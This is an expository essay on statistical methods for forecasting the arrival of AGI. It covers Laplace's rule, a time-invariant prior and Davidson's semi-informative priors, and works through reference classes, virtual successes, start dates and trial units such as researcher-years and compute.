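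*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) studies the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. It shows that this tendency arises naturally with constant or increasing hazards, as long as their size is uncertain, though people often assume it requires a falling hazard. A forecaster can therefore believe that the search for AGI gets a little more productive every year and still, after enough years of failure, lower her estimate of the chance that it succeeds next year.

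### Removing the unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) try to remove the arbitrary choice of trial length. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake and want the chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into $N$ trials gives $(N+1)/(2N+1)$, which approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

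The two disagree because a uniform prior over decades and a uniform prior over years are different beliefs. Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior on the rate that stays the same when someone switches from years to months. If the new unit multiplies every rate by a constant $c$, the prior must satisfy $c\,f(c\lambda)=f(\lambda)$, and only $f(\lambda)\propto 1/\lambda$ does. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, from one event a day to one in a billion years and beyond in both directions. Because there are infinitely many such ranges, the weights add up to infinity, so it isn't a true probability distribution. Bayes' rule can still turn it into one when there is evidence against both extremes. Quiet years count against very high rates, and events count against rates near zero. After $S$ events in $T$ years the forecaster has a gamma distribution with $a=S$ and $b=T$, and the chance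 of nothing in the next $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{S} = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}$$

For AGI, $S$ is zero. The formula then gives a 100% chance that nothing ever happens, because without a single success there is no evidence against rates arbitrarily close to zero. Sevilla and Erdil repair this by adding one virtual success, which gives

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-1} = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

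They reach the same formula in two other ways. One applies Laplace's rule to ever shorter trials and takes the limit, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. The other uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that favours short computer programs. It considers only programs that print $k$ zeros and then ones forever, gives each a weight of about $1/k^2$, and discards those that would already have printed a one. They also note that the virtual success has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to be at any point in the whole wait. She then has an even chance of being in the first half, and so of having at least as long to go as she has already waited.

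For the sixteen years after 2020, the rule gives a $16/80$, or 20%, chance of AGI. At the end of 2026, it will give $10/80$, or 12.5%, for AGI by 2036. Unlike Laplace's rule with yearly trials, it gives the same forecast whether time is counted in years or months, but by 2020 the two rules' forecasts differed little.

The time-invariant rule is still too optimistic. One month after work on AGI began, it would have given a 99% chance of success within ten years, and after one year it would have given 91%. The forecast no longer depends on an arbitrary trial length, but it now depends on how long the forecaster happens to have been watching. When $T=0$, the rule gives no usable forecast. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes low rates unlikely by assumption, that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and that nobody should use it to forecast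 much further ahead than the observation period. They recommend a better-informed prior, such as Davidson's, where background information is available.

Evidence can make the choice of prior unimportant, but only if events have happened. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Using the three most recent earthquakes of that size, they get 38% from the $1/\lambda$ prior and 24% from Laplace's rule with monthly trials. Using fourteen, back to 1906, they get 44% from the same prior and 40% from Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The virtual success matters most when there are zero events, as with AGI.

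The rule also needs a start date, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. Using the yearly version, Davidson finds that counting from 1800 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 7%, and counting from 2000 raises it to 43%. The rule cannot be used to judge whether AGI is possible. The chance of continued failure, $T/(T+t)$, shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the rule implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. This follows because Sevilla and Erdil assume from the outset that success is possible, and they say that a record of failures alone cannot show how likely that assumption is to be true.

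### Lasting as long again

Under the time-invariant rule, the median remaining wait after $Y$ years of failure is another $Y$ years, so seventy years of waiting for AGI would give a median of about seventy more. The mean remaining wait is infinite, because the chance of a very long wait shrinks too slowly. People often shorten the rule to say that a thing that has lasted $Y$ years should last about $Y$ more, which is right for the median but not the mean. Davidson's rough summary, "another X years on average", is therefore misleading if readers take "average" to mean the mean.

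*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the condition for the mean remaining lifetime to be proportional to age. The probability density of total lifetimes must fall as a power of the lifetime with an exponent above 2. The continuous form of Laplace's rule has an exponent of exactly 2, so it narrowly fails this condition. The table applies the formula $(T/(T+t))^a$ for three values of $a$, the number of virtual successes.

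| Virtual successes $a$ | Hazard after $Y$ years | Median remaining wait | Mean remaining wait | AGI in 2021–2036, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1/(2Y)$ | $3Y$ | infinite | 11% |
| 1 | $1/Y$ | $Y$ | infinite | 20% |
| 2 | $2/Y$ | $0.41Y$ | $Y$ | 36% |

The slogan is true of the mean wait only if the forecaster assumes two virtual successes, which almost doubles the estimated chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considers half a virtual success plausible and says that it would change the slogan's $Y$ to $2Y$. That figure is one divided by the current hazard, but the median wait is $3Y$ because the hazard keeps falling with each year of failure.

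The larger objection is that the slogan ignores everything except age. Davidson gives the example of a new building. Applied correctly to a building that has stood for a month, the rule leads to the silly conclusion that it should stand for about another month. The time-invariant rule would give it a 1 in 601 chance of standing for fifty more years. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he adds that the yearly rule would have given a 50% chance to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, collapsing in its first year, and to a nuclear war in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had the bomb. The argument about a random moment fails here too, because anyone looking at a month-old building knows it is near the beginning of its life.

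In the gamma model with one virtual success, the median remaining wait after $Y$ years is $b+Y$, where $b$ is the median wait the forecaster expected at the start. For the building, $b$ might be sixty years, and one month of age adds almost nothing to it. The slogan works when $b$ is small compared with $Y$, meaning the thing has already lasted far longer than the forecaster first expected. Davidson gives Christianity as a plausible case, since his main reason for expecting it to last a long time is that it already has.

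AGI is a harder case, because the answer depends on what it was reasonable to think in 1956. If a forecaster gave even odds then of success within twenty years, after seventy years of failure her median wait would be ninety more years and her chance of success in the next ten would be 10%, close to the slogan's seventy years and 12.5%. If she gave even odds of success within three hundred years, her median wait would be 370 more years and her ten-year chance 2.6%. In that case, seventy years without AGI is about what she expected, and she already had most of her pessimism before the work began.

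## The semi-informative prior: choosing how hard the problem looked at the start

Davidson's semi-informative priors make that 1956 judgement an explicit input. He keeps Laplace's model, in which each year is a trial with the same unknown chance $p$ of producing AGI, but replaces the uniform prior over $p$ with one that the forecaster can shape. He calls it semi-informative because it draws on general knowledge, such as how long ambitious research usually takes. Other versions of his model count trials in researcher-years or computation and give higher estimates. The basic version, with one trial per calendar year, already includes the choice that he finds matters most.

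### A prior the forecaster can shape

The prior is a beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. Setting both parameters to 1 gives Laplace's uniform prior, and setting both to one half gives the Jeffreys prior. The average value of $p$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A failed trial has probability $1-p$, so each failure multiplies the curve by $1-p$, which raises $\beta$ by one and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. After $N$ failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+N)$.

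Davidson rewrites this in terms that are easier to argue about. The first-trial probability, $1/m$, is the estimate before any work has begun, so $m=(\alpha+\beta)/\alpha$. The number of virtual successes, $v$, is just $\alpha$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\alpha$ gives

$$P(\text{next trial succeeds}) = \frac{1}{m+N/v}$$

The first term in the denominator measures how hard the problem looked at the start, and the second measures how much harder it looks after $N$ failures. The gamma model has the same form, with $a=v$ and $b=vm$. $N$ depends on the regime start-time, the date before which failure to build AGI counts as uninformative. With a start at the end of 1956, $N$ was 64 at the end of 2020 and will be 70 if 2026 ends without AGI.

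For one virtual success, the chance of success within the next $n$ trials cancels in the same way as Laplace's rule:

$$1-\frac{N+m-1}{N+m}\times\frac{N+m}{N+m+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+m+n-2}{N+m+n-1} = \frac{n}{N+m-1+n}$$

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the formula gives $16/(64+99+16)$, or 8.9%, for the sixteen years after 2020. The table shows the results for other values.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years of work | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036 | Even odds by |
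|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |

The 2021–2036 column matches Davidson's published figures. The last two columns assume that 2026 ends without AGI. His preferred single value is 1/300, which gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2395, more than three centuries after the survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

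With one virtual success, the survival function has a single parameter, as in the gamma model. This parameter, $M=m-1$, is the median wait that the forecaster expected at the start.

$$S(t) = \frac{M}{M+t}$$

A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a median wait, judged in 1956, of 299 years. Stating the prior as a wait also avoids the dependence on an arbitrary trial length that was a problem for Laplace's rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks the field had a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years. She needs $M=180$ if she counts in years and $M=2{,}160$ if she counts in months, but the chance of success in the first ten years is 5.3% either way.

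Statisticians call the resulting distribution over waiting times beta-geometric, because it averages the geometric distribution (the year-by-year version of the exponential) over a beta prior. With a first-year probability of 1/300, the unconditional probability of success in a given year falls to a quarter of its starting value by about year 300, then shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the time elapsed. The distribution has a long tail, with a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With half a virtual success, the 3% rises to 12%.

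### Four reference classes

Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the chance of AGI by 2036 by six, and seventy years of failure provide little evidence about which value is right. The probability of seventy failures in a row is 93% if the first-trial probability is 1/1000 and 59% if it is 1/100, so the record favours the lower value by only about 1.6 to 1. Davidson therefore bases his choice on four reference classes. He uses each one to set a floor, a ceiling or a point estimate, then weighs them by how well AGI fits each class. He calls all of the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction.

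The class he trusts most is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. His shorter summary gives two examples of success. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945, and treatments for infection were primitive in 1900, yet most of today's classes of antibiotic were on the market by 1962. The full report lists eleven advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. A forecaster who took that list at face value would set the first-trial probability at 1/76.

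Davidson goes lower because the list contains only successes. His conservative reading is a 25% chance within 100 years, which gives 1/300, since $100/(299+100)$ is 25%. His optimistic reading, 50% within 50 years, gives 1/50. He thinks nobody should go below 3% within 100 years, which gives 1/3000. In the summary he argues for at least 5% within the first 50 years, which gives about 1/1000, the bottom of his final range.

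So the step from 1/76 to 1/300 is a correction for missing failures, and its size is a guess. The Kaplan–Meier method could handle the same problem for mathematical conjectures because someone had listed the open ones alongside the solved ones. Davidson suggests compiling a similar list for the central goals of research fields as future work. Some of the starting dates were also chosen in hindsight. Nobody in 1930 was trying to build an atomic bomb, so those fifteen years show how fast physics moved but are weak evidence of how long a field takes to reach a goal its researchers announced at the start. AI researchers did announce their goal at the start, so the comparison is probably too favourable to AGI.

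Davidson uses past developments that transformed work and society to set a ceiling on the annual chance of AGI. He counts two, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in about 10,000 years would be 1 in 5,000 a year. But technology improves much faster now than in ancient times, so he assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Depending on how he measures progress, the chance for 1957 is between 1/40 and 1/130. This treats all the technological progress in human history as equal to 80 to 260 years at the 1957 pace. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its chance should be no higher, and he sets the ceiling at 1/100.

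The proportionality assumption accounts for most of that ceiling, raising it by a factor of 38 to 125. Counting a third revolution would also raise the ceiling by half. Davidson concedes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case the class is empty. He gives the class some weight, though not much.

Davidson checks his method against other ambitious technologies now under development. If serious research effort justifies a decent probability for AGI, it should justify one for every other ambitious technological goal, and together those probabilities should not imply an implausible number of revolutions. He supposes that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that he would expect fewer than 0.5 successes among them in ten years. If each has gone as long without success as AI has, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives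 each a 5.8% chance over the next decade. That makes 0.58 expected successes among the ten, slightly above his limit. At 1/300 the total is 0.27, close to the 0.25 that he uses as a stricter limit. He chose both the ten and the 0.5 himself, and he puts very little weight on the result.

Mathematical conjectures, the class he weights least, supply the only point estimate that rests on systematic data: the yearly rate of 1 in 170.

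Davidson doesn't use a formula to combine these. He favours the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leans towards its upper end, and gives 1/300, "perhaps higher", as a single figure. Several arguments support the upper limits, but the lower limit depends on a single premise, that a serious field deserved at least a 5% chance of reaching its central aim within fifty years. Someone might reject that premise because, for example, AI in 1956 looked more like a summer project than a field comparable to physics. The only other support for a lower limit in the four classes would then come from the conjectures, which Davidson discounts.

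Davidson has one more reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had put 20% on AGI being impossible. If her first-trial probability was 1/100, the 64 years of failure to 2020 would raise that 20% to 29%. At 1/20 it would rise to 52%, and at 1/10 to 67%. Davidson finds the larger jumps implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak reason to stay below 1/100. He is using what seems a sensible belief in 2020 to infer what someone should have believed in 1956, which is legitimate but lets events after 1956 slightly influence the prior.

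### How much a failure should count

As in the gamma model, more virtual successes mean the forecaster was surer of her starting estimate. A small number spreads her belief towards the extremes, where AGI is either very easy or nearly hopeless. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, helped Davidson connect the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, the forecaster could be confident and should use more virtual successes. If it half-belongs to several classes that differ a lot, she should use fewer.

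To find a sensible number, he asks how far a century of failure ought to move someone who started at 1/100.

| Virtual successes | Estimate after 50 failures | Estimate after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

If the true chance were 1% a year, a century of failure would happen 37% of the time. Davidson calls that somewhat surprising, so the estimate should drop by more than it does in the last row. But an elevenfold drop is far too much. He prefers values from 0.5 to 1 and would be surprised if many readers chose values far outside 0.5 to 2.

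Davidson does not measure confidence by the total number of virtual trials, successes and failures combined, because doing so gives odd results for hard problems. With twenty virtual trials, twenty real failures halve the estimate whatever the first-trial probability was, from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/500 to 1/1000. But someone who thought the chance was 1 in 500 should find twenty failures unremarkable. Fixing the number of virtual successes avoids this, because the same number of failures then always adds the same amount to the denominator.

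Using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 has a modest effect on near-term forecasts. For 2021–2036, it lowers the probability of AGI from 8.9% to 6.4% at a first-trial probability of 1/100, from 4.2% to 3.6% at 1/300, and from 1.5% to 1.4% at 1/1000. These gaps overstate the effect for a forecaster who starts from a belief about the first century. If she wants roughly even odds of success within 100 years, she needs a first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success and something nearer 1/50 with half of one, so the forecast for 2036 drops only to 8.0%. The effect grows with the horizon. At 1/100, the same change lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

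### When the clock starts

Davidson also considers start dates other than 1956: 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; 1945, the year of the first digital computer; and 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a machine with computing power comparable to the brain's. Someone could also argue for 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate parts of their work and AGI would automate all of it. The table gives the chance of AGI in 2021–2036 for one virtual success.

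| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | 5000 BC, all years equal | 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% | 1.3% |

Counting every year since 5000 BC equally makes AGI look very unlikely, whatever the first-trial probability. Weighting the years so that those before 1956 count as 139 modern ones reverses most of this drop in the forecasts. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 or below, moving the start date from 1956 to as late as 2000 hardly changes the forecasts.

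Suppose the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there have been $m$ failures since the start date. With one virtual success, the forecast depends only on the sum $m+N$. Someone who starts at 5000 BC with 1/100 and counts 139 failures before 1956 has the same beliefs from 1956 on as someone who starts in 1956 with 1/239. Arguing for an earlier start therefore amounts to arguing that AGI looked harder in 1956. An early start can't change a low estimate much, since 139 earlier failures only lower 1/1,000 to 1/1,139.

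### What failure alone can justify

Seventy years without success, a common argument for scepticism about AGI, is not enough in this formula to bring the chance for 2021–2036 down to 1%. That requires the denominator $N+m-1+n$ to reach 1,600. The 64 past failures and the 16 years of the forecast contribute only 80, so $m-1$ must be 1,520. A sceptic who gives 1% would therefore need to have thought in 1956 that the median wait was about 1,500 years, which means nearly all of her pessimism dates from before the research began.

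The opposite case is a forecaster who thought AGI would be easy, giving the first trial Laplace's probability of 1/2, and who counts as many failures as she can. Starting in 5000 BC and weighting the years by economic growth gives her 284 failures by 2020, the largest of Davidson's three totals. Her chance of AGI by 2036 is still 5.3%. Davidson concludes that the record of failure can't justify a probability much below 5%, and that it mainly lowers the estimates of people who expected AGI soon.

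Using very few virtual successes avoids this. With 0.1 virtual successes, a first-trial probability of 1/100 leads to a 2.0% chance by 2036. The forecaster must have believed from the start that AGI was either quite easy or extremely hard, like the forecaster torn between a 4% chance and a dead end. Seventy years without success are then strong evidence that it is extremely hard. Davidson dismisses such a prior because none of the evidence he admits supports it. But the belief can be reasonable when what's missing is an idea. Someone in 1956 might have thought that general intelligence either had a simple trick behind it, which a few decades of searching would turn up, or had no trick at all. That person should learn much more from failure than Davidson's forecaster does.

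### Trials that are not independent

One objection to the prior is that research isn't a series of independent attempts. For example, the prior makes 1957 the single most likely year for AGI, although AGI was clearly more likely in 1970, when researchers had more work to build on. Davidson concedes that the independence assumption is unrealistic and offers several replies, which he develops further in his response to the review by Hájek and Strasser.

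One reply is to start the model later, at 1966 if AGI had no chance in the field's first ten years. Davidson admits that this is crude, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping in 1966. He also built models in which AGI needs several achievements, in parallel or in sequence. These give very low chances early on, but after 20 to 50 years their yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's. For this comparison he fixes the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at the same value in every model.

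Davidson's broadest reply is that the result depends on the inputs rather than the mathematical form. If the model is read as a direct statement of belief, the height of its curve in the 2020s and 2030s depends mainly on how hard the problem looked, how much failure counts and how fast effort grows. To test this, he keeps the first-trial probability fixed but holds the unconditional probability constant instead of letting it decline, as it does in his own model. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the chance for 2021–2036 rises from 1.5% to 1.6%. At 1/300 it rises from 4.2% to 5.3%, and at 1/100 it nearly doubles, from 8.9% to 16%.

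The lognormal is a harder test because its hazard rises before it falls, which a beta-geometric's hazard can't do whatever the inputs. A lognormal with the same median as the 1/300 prior, 299 years, and the same 25% chance of AGI in the first century gives a 4.5% chance of AGI in 2021–2036, given failure to 2020. The 1/300 prior gives 4.2%. Davidson lists the lognormal among eleven distributions that he thinks his framework can't imitate and that he hasn't examined. At least two of the others are closer to his framework than he supposes. The Lomax distribution is what his framework becomes when the trials get very short, and the Yule–Simon distribution is a beta-geometric with one virtual failure.

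The reply holds up well for smooth curves, with one exception. Suppose again that the forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century of work, but thinks none of that chance fell before 2021 because a prerequisite was missing. Spreading the 25% evenly over 2021–2056 gives an 11% chance by 2036, well over twice Davidson's figure. Davidson recognises this exception, but thinks it would be unreasonable for someone in deep ignorance to single out a stretch of years as promising or hopeless. That is fair for the isolated forecaster, who has no evidence about prerequisites, but the shape of the curve matters a great deal to anyone who has such evidence. A late start-time is the only way to express it within the model.

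His reply also has a consequence that is less comfortable for the framework. If the form makes so little difference, a cruder calculation should give nearly the same answer, and it does. This calculation takes the chance of AGI within the first 100 years and assigns 16% of it to any sixteen of those years. At 1/300 that gives $0.25\times0.16$, or 4.0%, against the model's 4.2%. At 1/1000 it gives 1.5%, and at 1/100 it gives 8%, against 8.9%. The beta prior, the virtual successes and the updating on failure change the forecast for the 2020s and 2030s by about a tenth at most across the range that Davidson favours. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how likely he thinks a serious research field was, in 1956, to reach its central goal within a century.

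### Choosing the comparison

A forecaster who states her prior as a median wait can ignore the LessWrong complaint about the "first trial", but she still has to compare AGI with something to choose the wait. Reviewers proposed reference classes beyond Davidson's four, including ancient ambitions, hard business problems, and the time from a technology's conception to its realisation. Davidson records these suggestions without working them out. For computers, the last one gives a wait of roughly a century, since Babbage was designing a general-purpose computing machine in the 1830s and Turing described a universal one in 1936. A median wait of a century gives a first-trial probability of about 1/100, the top of Davidson's range.

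The six ancient ambitions on the list are immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last. If people have wanted all six since 5000 BC, Davidson's weighted count gives each about 200 to 280 modern years. That makes one success in 1,200 to 1,700 years, a rate below the bottom of his range, 1/1000. However, no organised science pursued most of these goals for most of that time, and some may be impossible. Two classes that his own reviewers thought relevant therefore fall at or beyond opposite ends of his range.

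A related worry is that the method would give decent odds to absurd events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would differ. Alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone works on their goal now, and a forecaster should put more initial weight on its being impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist. This is sensible, but the safeguard comes from the forecaster's choice of inputs, not from the formula. Someone less impressed by the AI field as it stood in 1956 could choose inputs that make AGI improbable too.

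A single probability such as "4% by 2036" also doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but ten tails in a row should change a person's estimate only for the coin of unknown bias. The virtual successes represent this difference in the model, but the final probability leaves it out. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI may choose differently given a firm 4% than given a 4% averaged over wildly different views of the problem. Davidson's range of 1.5% to 9% gives some sense of the spread, but its ends are his judgements about plausible inputs, not the limits of a statistical interval.

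Testing the method against history would do more for its credibility than another argument about reference classes. As future research, Davidson suggests collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, choosing inputs for each as he did for AGI, and checking whether about a quarter of those given a 25% chance happened.

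## What counts as a trial: years, researchers or compute

A model with one trial per calendar year gives 1956 and 2019 the same weight, though perhaps ten people worked on AI in 1956 and about 22,400 published research on it in 2019. Davidson tries two other units, total researcher-years so far and the compute used in the largest training run so far. His central estimate of the chance of AGI in 2021–2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

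The increase from 4% to 8% comes entirely from changing the unit. Much of the further increase to 15% comes from the other priors and later start dates he averages in for compute. If he uses the same prior for compute, he gets 7% or 13%, depending on how much developers spend.

### Why a trial is a percentage

Davidson counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years rises by 1%. He derives this from Jones's growth equation:

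$$\dot A = \delta L A^{\varphi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology, $\dot A$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\varphi$ is positive if past progress helps present researchers and negative if it slows them down.

Divide both sides by $A^{\varphi}$ and add up over time. The right side becomes $\delta R$, where $R$ is the total number of researcher-years so far. As long as $\varphi$ is below 1, the left side adds up to $A^{1-\varphi}/(1-\varphi)$, so

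$$A = \left[(1-\varphi)\,\delta R\right]^{m}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1-\varphi}$$

Technology $A$ is proportional to $R^m$, where $R$ is total research. A 1% rise in $R$ therefore multiplies $A$ by $1.01^m$, however large $R$ already is. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, then $m$ is 2, and 1% more research produces about 2% more technology.

One more assumption links this to AGI: every 1% rise in $A$ has the same unknown chance of producing it. Every 1% rise in $R$ then has a constant chance too. The forecaster doesn't need to know $\varphi$, because its effect is absorbed into a chance she was estimating anyway. The number of trials between two totals is

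$$\frac{\ln(R_2/R_1)}{\ln 1.01}$$

Each doubling of total researcher-years counts as about 70 trials, whether from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. The formula does not work if the total starts at zero, so Davidson assumes that people had done some relevant research before 1956. If the field grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of trials each year is constant, so this approach naturally extends the calendar-year model.

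The evidence for $\varphi<1$ is good. With $\varphi=1$, adding researchers would raise the percentage growth rate of technology, but during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while that rate stayed roughly constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, cites estimates well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also put the exponent below 1, before counting any help from AI itself.

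The assumption of a constant chance per 1% improvement in technology has much less support. Davidson defends it by arguing that his uncertainty about the effort AGI needs covers several orders of magnitude, and that each 1% seems to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress. This is reasonable for a technology that improves gradually, but harder to defend for a missing idea, because a field can make many 1% improvements by tuning existing methods.

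### Counting every researcher-year equally

A more obvious unit is one researcher-year, with the same chance of success whoever does it and whenever. This is the effort-scaled hazard of the constant-rate models, except that the forecaster doesn't know the rate. With one virtual success, her survival function is $M/(M+R)$, where $M$ is the median number of researcher-years she expected AGI to take. If $R$ grows at a steady rate $g$ and reaches $M$ at date $t^*$, then

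$$S(t) = \frac{M}{M+R(t)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{g(t-t^*)}}$$

Half of her probability falls between the date when $R$ is $M/3$ and the date when it is $3M$. A field growing at 11% a year crosses that ninefold range in 21 years, so her vague belief about effort becomes a confident belief about dates, with a spike of probability around $t^*$. Davidson objects that nobody in 1956 had grounds for strongly favouring success after fifty years of work over success after thirty or seventy.

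He also objects that the forecaster never loses confidence. Once $R$ is much larger than $M$, each year adds about a tenth to all previous research, and the growing number of attempts exactly offsets her falling estimate of each one's chance of success. Her chance for the next year settles at about 10% and stays there even after a thousand years of failure. But this objection relies on an impossible case. A field of ten researchers growing at 11% a year would outnumber the world's present population within two centuries, and once it stopped growing, her yearly chance would fall. The spike is therefore the better reason to reject the unit.

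Jones's equation doesn't give the researcher-year much support as a unit either. A researcher-year has a constant chance of producing AGI if $\varphi$ is exactly 1, but there is no evidence for that value. The chance is also constant if $\varphi$ is exactly 0 and every absolute rise in $A$ counts equally. But each successive 1% of progress would then be more likely than the last to produce AGI, and Davidson's impression is that impressive breakthroughs have not become more frequent in this way.

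He also considered a compromise in which the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of the number of people working that year. Crowding then reduces returns within a year but not from one year to the next, and the number of trials per year rises linearly as the field grows exponentially. He finds the results plausible but has no simple derivation for this approach.

### Carrying the prior over to researchers

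A first-trial probability of 1/300 was a judgement about one year's work in a research field. To apply it when a trial is a 1% increase in total research, Davidson assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate the total rises by 1% about four times a year, so he sets the probability for each 1% low enough that the forecast for such a field matches the calendar-year forecast. The two forecasts for AI then differ only if AI research grows faster or slower than a typical field.

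At 11% growth, a year holds

$$k = \frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 1.043} \approx 2.5$$

ordinary years' worth of trials. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 new attempts:

$$\frac{16k}{299+64k+16k} \approx 8\%$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $k$ shows that rapid growth has the same effect as a more optimistic prior. AI's 11% growth is equivalent to ordinary growth with a median wait, as of 1956, of 120 years instead of 299.

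The table gives his results for 2021–2036, assuming one virtual success and a start in 1956. Each column uses a different first-trial probability per calendar year.

| Unit of effort | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Researcher-years, 3% growth | 11% | 7.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Researcher-years, 7% growth | 14% | 11% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
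| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 16% | 13% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| Researcher-years, 16% growth | 17% | 15% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Researcher-years, 21% growth | 17% | 16% | 11% | 5.3% |

Growth raises the estimate most for forecasters who thought AGI would be hard. Between 3% and 21% growth, the estimate rises almost fivefold in the last column but only by about half in the first. As $k$ grows, every column approaches $16/80$, or 20%, the estimate from Laplace's rule. The forecast can exceed 20% only if growth is faster than in the past, because steady growth adds past failures and future attempts in the same proportion.

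The data on growth are poor because nobody has counted AI researchers consistently. Attendance at the largest conferences rose 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. The number of AI publications rose 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but only 3% a year in the last decade of that period. If there were ten researchers in 1956, reaching 22,400 in 2019 required growth of 13% a year, and reaching the 200,000 estimated by the Chinese company Tencent required 17%. Davidson's 11% comes from counting papers, so it also depends on how many papers each researcher writes.

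The 4.3% for a typical field is no firmer, because it is growth in a national total, in which a few big, slow-growing fields can outweigh many small, fast-growing ones. Using 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, lowers the central estimate from 7.9% to 5.1%. One argument for the higher rate is that the reference class Davidson trusts most is made up of fields that reached ambitious goals, and such fields probably attracted people quickly while they were succeeding. If 1/300 already reflects their growth, then adjusting for AI's growth counts some of it twice. Davidson raises this possibility and says he tried to avoid it when choosing 1/300.

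The researcher-year model records more failures, so it is more sensitive to the inputs that determine how failures count. Halving the virtual successes lowers the central estimate from 7.9% to 5.8% and the high estimate from 15% to 8.8%. Counting from 2000 instead raises them to 10% and 25%. The same changes made little difference to the low and central estimates in the calendar-year model.

### Compute as the unit

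For compute, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred to use the total compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. His equation is the one above, with growth in the largest training run replacing the number of researchers.

To carry the prior over, he needs an exchange rate $X$, the number of doublings of compute worth one doubling of total researcher-years. He bases it on an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on the image-recognition test ImageNet by a factor of 44, or 5.5 doublings, in seven years. At 11% annual growth, researcher-years doubled about once in the same period, so $X$ is about 5. One ordinary year's trial, or 4.3% more research, then corresponds to a little over 20% more compute.

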